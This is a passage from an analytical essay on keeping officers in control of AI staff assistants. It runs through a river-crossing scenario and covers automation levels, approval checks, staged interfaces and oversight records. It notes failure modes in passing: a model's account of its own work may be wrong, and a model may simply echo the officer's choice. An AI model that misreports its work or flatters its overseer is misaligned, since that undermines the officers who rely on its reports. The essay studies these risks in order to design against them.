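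The rule holds only if a moderate level of automation keeps people involved enough to catch errors. An assistant that only produces text never goes above level 4 for the choice of site, so every such assistant complies with the rule, including the one that leaves out the patrol's report. In the battlefield experiment, lowering the level from 4 to 2 did not protect against wrong advice. The National Academies committee found that intermediate levels gave people better situation awareness than full automation did, but generally not enough to solve the problem.

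This rule fails for staff assistants, because a brigade could follow it exactly and be no safer. A limit of level 5 is still worth having for an assistant that can send orders, but it amounts to requiring approval before the assistant sends them.

### Set the level separately for each stage

This rule lets a designer automate the stages where automation is safe without automating the others. In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke apply it to AI decision aids. They argue that designers often automate a person's analysis when they only meant to support it. They propose lowering the level of automation at chosen points to slow people down and make them think. They call this friction and treat it as a design resource.

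A designer can follow this rule only if the stages have separate controls. A single chat answer has none, but a program can create them by running the model once for each stage and waiting for the officer between stages. The rule therefore holds if the interface adds these controls.

### Judge a design first by its effects on people

The 2000 paper put human performance first, and reliability and the consequences of errors second, because a machine that works well by itself can still make the person using it perform worse. That reason applies as much to a language model as to an autopilot, so the rule still holds. It is burdensome to follow, though, because someone has to measure how people perform with the system, and the system has to stay the same long enough for the results to apply. New models arrive on GenAI.mil every few months, so a brigade would have to repeat its tests.

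Designers can't apply the criteria in a strict order. People check a machine less as it becomes more reliable, so a designer has to know its reliability to predict how it will affect them.

Accuracy alone can also miss the effect. In an experiment by Benk and Miller (2026), *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. From the hit rate *H* (how often people accepted a theme that was there) and the false-alarm rate *F* (how often they accepted one that was not), Benk and Miller calculated

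d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) and c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)],

where Z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The value d′ measures how well people tell real themes from false ones, and c measures how much evidence they need before they accept one. A recommendation lowered c by 0.19 compared with no help, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

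If d′ is 1 and c falls by that larger amount, from 0.5 to 0.16, hits rise from 50% to 63% and false alarms rise from 16% to 25%. If half the themes are real, accuracy rises only from 67% to 69%. Officers whose threshold fell this way would accept more river banks that can't bear a vehicle, yet they would score slightly better in a trial that counted right answers.

Irons and colleagues, at Australia's national science agency, tried to use a score to choose between three designs. In *automation*, AI completes the task; in *augmentation*, it informs or advises a person who decides; and in *collaboration*, the two work through a problem in a sustained exchange. The score used 18 criteria, such as the stakes, the uncertainty and the need to keep up skills. Each answer scored 0 points if it favoured automation, 2 if it favoured keeping a person involved, and 4 if it favoured collaboration. Some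 criteria carried extra weight.

The scheme was tried on nine tasks from three kinds of scientific work. Photographing biological specimens scored lowest, at 16 points, which made it a candidate for automation. Three tasks scored 35 and were candidates for collaboration. The other five scored 24 to 30 and suited augmentation.

Two researchers scored each task, and about 20% of their scores were opposites, such as yes and no. Another 15% differed by less. Both researchers had helped to develop the criteria, so brigade staffs would probably disagree more. Adding up points also lets several minor factors outweigh a decisive one. The published ratings mark photographing specimens as high-stakes, yet it was the only task that the total assigned to automation. Irons and colleagues accept that some factors, such as an ethical reason to keep a person involved, may have to override the total.

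Choosing a crossing site would probably score high enough for collaboration. But a long chat with the assistant already counts as collaboration, so a designer could not use the score to decide whether the officer or the assistant should choose first.

### Tell the user what the machine is doing

The National Academies report distinguishes *display transparency*, a view of what the system is doing now, from *explainability*, an account of why it did something. People who can see a system's state and plans can anticipate its actions and step in sooner. The committee cites a review of 15 studies that found transparency reduced out-of-the-loop problems. In one experiment it describes, adding an agent's reasoning to the display raised the rate at which people correctly rejected its advice by 12%, and adding its uncertainty raised it by another 14%.

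The display has to reflect the machine's real state. An altitude reading comes from a sensor, but an assistant's description of its own work is generated text and may be wrong. The committee warns that even explanations with no meaningful new information can lead people to rely on a system too much.

The rule holds if the interface is changed so that the surrounding program, rather than the model, reports what happened. The program can record which documents it gave the model and which tools it ran, but not whether the model used a particular report. A message such as "46 of 46 reports supplied" would therefore be true and still leave the officer unaware of the soft bank. A separate result for each report, as in the display based on interdependence analysis, would be more informative.

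### Keep a person approving before action

The National Academies committee believes that people should generally have authority over AI systems, for ethical and practical reasons. Requiring approval gives a person the chance to stop an error before it takes effect. This works best when the person judges independently of the machine, but according to the committee's report, "humans cannot be viewed as independent adjudicators of AI recommendations."

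According to the committee, people often anchor on the recommendation and then gather information to agree or disagree with it. In one study it cites, air traffic controllers did better alone than with an imperfect system for detecting conflicts between aircraft.

Approval catches fewer errors when the officer's judgment is not independent of the assistant's. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that the assistant recommends the wrong site 10% of the time and an unaided officer would choose wrongly 20% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 2% of cases. If seeing a wrong recommendation raises the officer's error rate to 50%, the wrong site is approved in 5% of cases. Approval still halves the assistant's errors, but two and a half times as many get through as would if the errors were independent.

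Pausing the program for approval reliably prevents an order from going out without a click, whatever the officer knows. Approval works as a check on the order's contents if the interface is changed so the officer can form a view before seeing the recommendation.

| Rule | Condition | Does a chat assistant meet it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automate information more than decisions | the data stay in view | no, a summary replaces them | holds if the interface changes |
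| Keep high-risk decisions at a moderate level | a moderate level keeps people able to catch errors | no, level 4 can hide the evidence | fails |
| Set the level separately for each stage | each stage has its own control | no, one run produces all the text | holds if the interface changes |
| Judge first by effects on people | people can be tested on a stable system | partly, with repeated tests | holds |
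| Tell the user what the machine is doing | the display reflects the machine's real state | no, the model's account is generated text | holds if the interface changes |
| Keep a person approving before action | the approver judges independently | no, the recommendation comes first | holds if the interface changes |

### The crossing-site exchange in six steps

One redesign could make the changes these four rules require. The officer uploads the same documents and asks the same question, but the program divides the work into steps and waits for the officer after each one.

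1. **Sources.** The program shows the 46-row display from the interdependence analysis, widened from the state of the ground to anything in the reports about either site.
2. **Assessment.** A new run receives the original documents and the officer's corrections, but not the question about which site to use. It estimates the enemy's position and the state of the ground at both sites. The officer corrects this too.
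3. **Options.** The assistant lists ways to cross, with the evidence for and against each under the same headings. It doesn't rank them, and the officer can add others.
4. **The officer's choice.** The officer picks an option and writes a sentence explaining why.
5. **Recommendation.** The program now shows the assistant's recommendation. If it differs from the officer's choice, the officer decides whether to change it.
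6. **Draft.** The assistant writes the warning order for the option the officer has settled on, and the program highlights details that neither the officer nor division had specified, such as which battalion leads.

The officer now has a good chance of finding the patrol's report before choosing, and can ask the engineer company whether the ground has dried.

Every run needs access to the original reports, because a later step can't restore what an earlier one dropped, as the staff college's chain of agents showed. The run that produces the recommendation shouldn't receive the officer's choice, because the model might simply agree with it, which would make the comparison in step 5 worthless.

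The redesign doesn't guarantee a better decision. The officer could choose not to open the patrol's row, and even an unranked list can favour one site through which evidence it includes.

### Evidence on staged interfaces and what they cost

*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024) compared two staged systems of this general type with a chat system. The chat system listed its assumptions, which users could not edit, and immediately ran code for the entire task. The staged systems let users edit assumptions and intervene at certain points. For the river crossing, a comparable feature would let the officer correct the width of the river before the assistant compared the sites.

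Several experiments are relevant to whether the recommendation should come late. In one described by the National Academies committee, helicopter pilots tended to follow the specific flight path an advisory system gave them, even when better paths were available. Pilots whose display showed the constraints and several possible paths were more likely to choose the best one. The committee also cites work showing that decision quality depends on whether the person or the machine proposes first.

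In the word-puzzle experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation had a threshold that was not significantly different from that of people who had no help. Another group could explore alternatives but also saw a recommendation, and their threshold fell by 0.21. This suggests that the officer should see the options before the recommendation, because showing both together may not help.

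The result is weaker than it first appears, because the two designs differed by only 0.10. Compared with people who had no help, the threshold was 0.09 lower in the group given help without a recommendation and 0.19 lower in the group given only a recommendation. Benk and Miller also found that people who knew more about the task were no better protected from the shift, but their participants were laypeople, so this is weak evidence about experienced plans officers.

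The group without a recommendation averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, 68% longer than the 28.9 seconds with a recommendation alone, for about the same accuracy. For the crossing site, the six steps might take 25 minutes, with eight spent scanning 46 rows at ten seconds each and the rest spent checking the assessment, comparing the options and writing down a choice. An officer could read the original eight sentences in one or two minutes. The brigade at Fort Polk published its warning order within an hour, so 25 minutes would be a large share of the time available.

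The best order may depend on the time available. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people read documents and wrote an essay, with chatbot access early, late or throughout. Late access worked best when they had enough time, but early access helped when they didn't. An officer with ten minutes might therefore keep the source rows, write down a quick choice, and go straight to the recommendation.

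Added controls don't always slow people down. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) had people check a model's reasoning for errors. With ordinary written steps, they were right 73.5% of the time and took an average of 64.7 seconds. With an interactive graph of the steps, they were right 85.6% of the time and took 57.9 seconds. They also identified the exact faulty step 85.2% of the time with the graph, compared with 66.1% with the written steps. However, these errors were in the displayed reasoning, and a clearer display would not reveal a missing report.

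User acceptance is likely to be a problem. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that interfaces designed to make people think have reduced overreliance, but were often harder to use and less satisfying. Some of the Marine Corps students gave up on a far simpler tool in frustration. Officers could also get around the fourth step by typing a token answer such as "north, shorter crossing" to unlock the recommendation.

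Even a sincere first choice has drawbacks. Holmberg and colleagues point out that people who judge first still have to make sense of a separate analysis afterwards, and may anchor on their own prediction. An officer who has committed in writing to crossing in the north may resist a sound recommendation to cross in the south. The choice in step 4 should therefore be easy to revise, and nobody should treat a change of mind as a mistake.

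### Canter's workflow for staff officers

The six steps cover a single request, but most staff work passes through several offices. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026), a civilian strategic planner at the Pentagon, divides this process into five stages. A *requirement* arrives, an office receives the *assignment*, an action officer (a staff member who handles an assigned task from start to finish) does the *analysis* and produces a *deliverable*, and *implementation* follows.

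Canter illustrates the stages with a task that failed at all five. A departing official's memo had ordered several streams of operational and intelligence reporting merged into a new decision tool. The memo named no points of contact, and offices misrouted the task until it was weeks overdue. The plan also depended on technical infrastructure that didn't exist.

His advice differs by stage:

- **Requirement:** AI can start predictable tasks and point out gaps in guidance, but a person should own the task.
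- **Assignment:** Software with access to organisation charts and regulations should do the routing and flag unusual cases for a person.
- **Analysis:** This is the riskiest stage to automate. Officers should frame the problem themselves (who, what, when, where and why) before they use AI to break it down or criticise the plan.
- **Deliverable:** AI can save time on drafting and adapt a product to a senior official's preferences, but it can't make up for missing funds or a poor grasp of the organisation.
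- **Implementation:** Agents can collect updates and write status reports, while people supply the urgency.

This is the rule of setting each stage separately, with stages that fit office work better than the four from 2000. It also supports having the officer think before consulting the machine. Canter goes further than the six steps, in which the officer sees an assessment before making a choice. To follow his advice, the officer would write down what the brigade needs from a crossing site before uploading anything. An officer who wrote "must bear heavy vehicles on both banks" would be more likely to look for the patrol's report.

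The advice comes from one practitioner's experience. Canter states that an AI tool will consistently route work better than a human, but offers no test of this claim in staff work. Routing can also matter more than it seems, because an office that never receives a task can't object to it.

Canter also wants staffs to stop doing the stages strictly in order. In his example, one agent flags impossible requirements while a second scopes the goals and a third alerts the offices likely to be involved. That would remove many delays but appears to conflict with his advice on analysis, because an officer may begin from the agent's version of the problem if the agent has already scoped the goals.

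The two are compatible if the machines work simultaneously and the officer sees their results in sequence. The assistant can read all 46 reports and prepare a recommendation while the officer is still framing the problem, as long as the program withholds the recommendation until step 5. It is harder to alert other offices early without causing harm. A message telling the engineer company to expect a northern crossing would act as an informal warning order before anybody had chosen a site. A message saying "Expect a crossing tomorrow night, site undecided" would save most of the same time.

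Canter also proposes letting software skip some offices when delay would do more harm than incomplete coordination. He acknowledges that this is riskier than his other proposal, and would restrict it to older kinds of AI that follow explicit, human-written rules, so that someone can trace why an office was left out.

### What a signature shows

People usually take ownership of a document, such as an order or a contract, by signing it. In Divergent Options' *Options for Verifying AI-Drafted Defense Acquisition Documents* (2026), the independent researcher Andreas Ehstand explains why a signature is weak evidence that the reviewer checked the document. The record may contain only a draft, a final version and a signature, and the signature would look the same whether the reviewer compared a clause with its source, questioned an assumption or merely read a fluent text.

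In Ehstand's hypothetical example, a supplier's agreement allows delivery dates to move "only with written approval of the contracting authority". An AI summary shortens this to "may be adjusted". The reviewer signs, the schedule slips months later, and nobody can show whether anyone examined the missing approval condition.

Robles (2026), in *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?*, reports on a contractor's lawsuit alleging inappropriate use of AI in an Army contract award. The allegation doesn't show that the Army did anything wrong, but in such a dispute a record of what officials checked would be more useful than their signatures.

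Ehstand describes two options and recommends neither. Under one, an organisation would require a short oversight record for every AI-assisted document above a set value or risk. It would state which version the reviewer saw, what the reviewer checked against which source, what decision the reviewer made between which alternatives, and who released the document on what authority. Where the reviewer checked nothing, the record would read "observed only". For the crossing order, it might contain:

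- *Version:* second draft, 1425.
- *Checked:* the 1800 deadline for the bridging equipment, against the engineer company's reply.
- *Observed only:* the paragraph on route reconnaissance.
- *Decision:* the southern site over the northern one, because of the 0540 patrol report.
- *Released by:* the operations officer, on the commander's authority.

Such records would help an organisation learn where reviews catch errors and where they have become routine. Keeping them would also take time, and reviewers might mark everything as checked out of habit. As Ehstand notes, the record can't prove that a check took place or that it worked. The proposal uses terminology from Ehstand's own draft for an internet standards body, which has not endorsed it.

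Under the other option, most documents would go through the usual process, and an independent reviewer would compare only the most consequential content with its source: conditions, exceptions, approval authorities and delivery obligations. The reviewer would check all of the highest-value contracts and a sample of the others. This concentrates attention where an omission would do most harm, but errors elsewhere get no extra check, and sampling can easily miss rare ones. If 2 of 200 documents contain a serious omission and the reviewer samples 20, the chance of missing both is

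(180 × 179) / (200 × 199) ≈ 81%.

Whether a reviewer starts with the staff order or with the reports also matters. The crossing order doesn't refer to the patrol's report, so a reviewer can find the omission only by starting with the reports and checking how the order dealt with each one.

The design of the approval button can also affect how carefully users check suggestions. Most commercial writing tools let users accept every suggestion at once, according to *Think Before You Accept* (2026). Its experiment compared this design with one that required a separate decision on each of eight suggestions, and another that also required a written reason for each decision. Four of the suggestions were deliberately flawed. A staff college could run the same comparison with warning orders, planting errors in some paragraphs and counting how many users catch with each form of approval.

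The six-step exchange would produce much of Ehstand's record automatically. The program could log which reports the officer opened, the officer's first choice and reason, the assistant's recommendation, and any change between them. For example, the log would show that the officer opened the patrol's report before choosing the northern site, but not whether the officer read as far as the soft bank.
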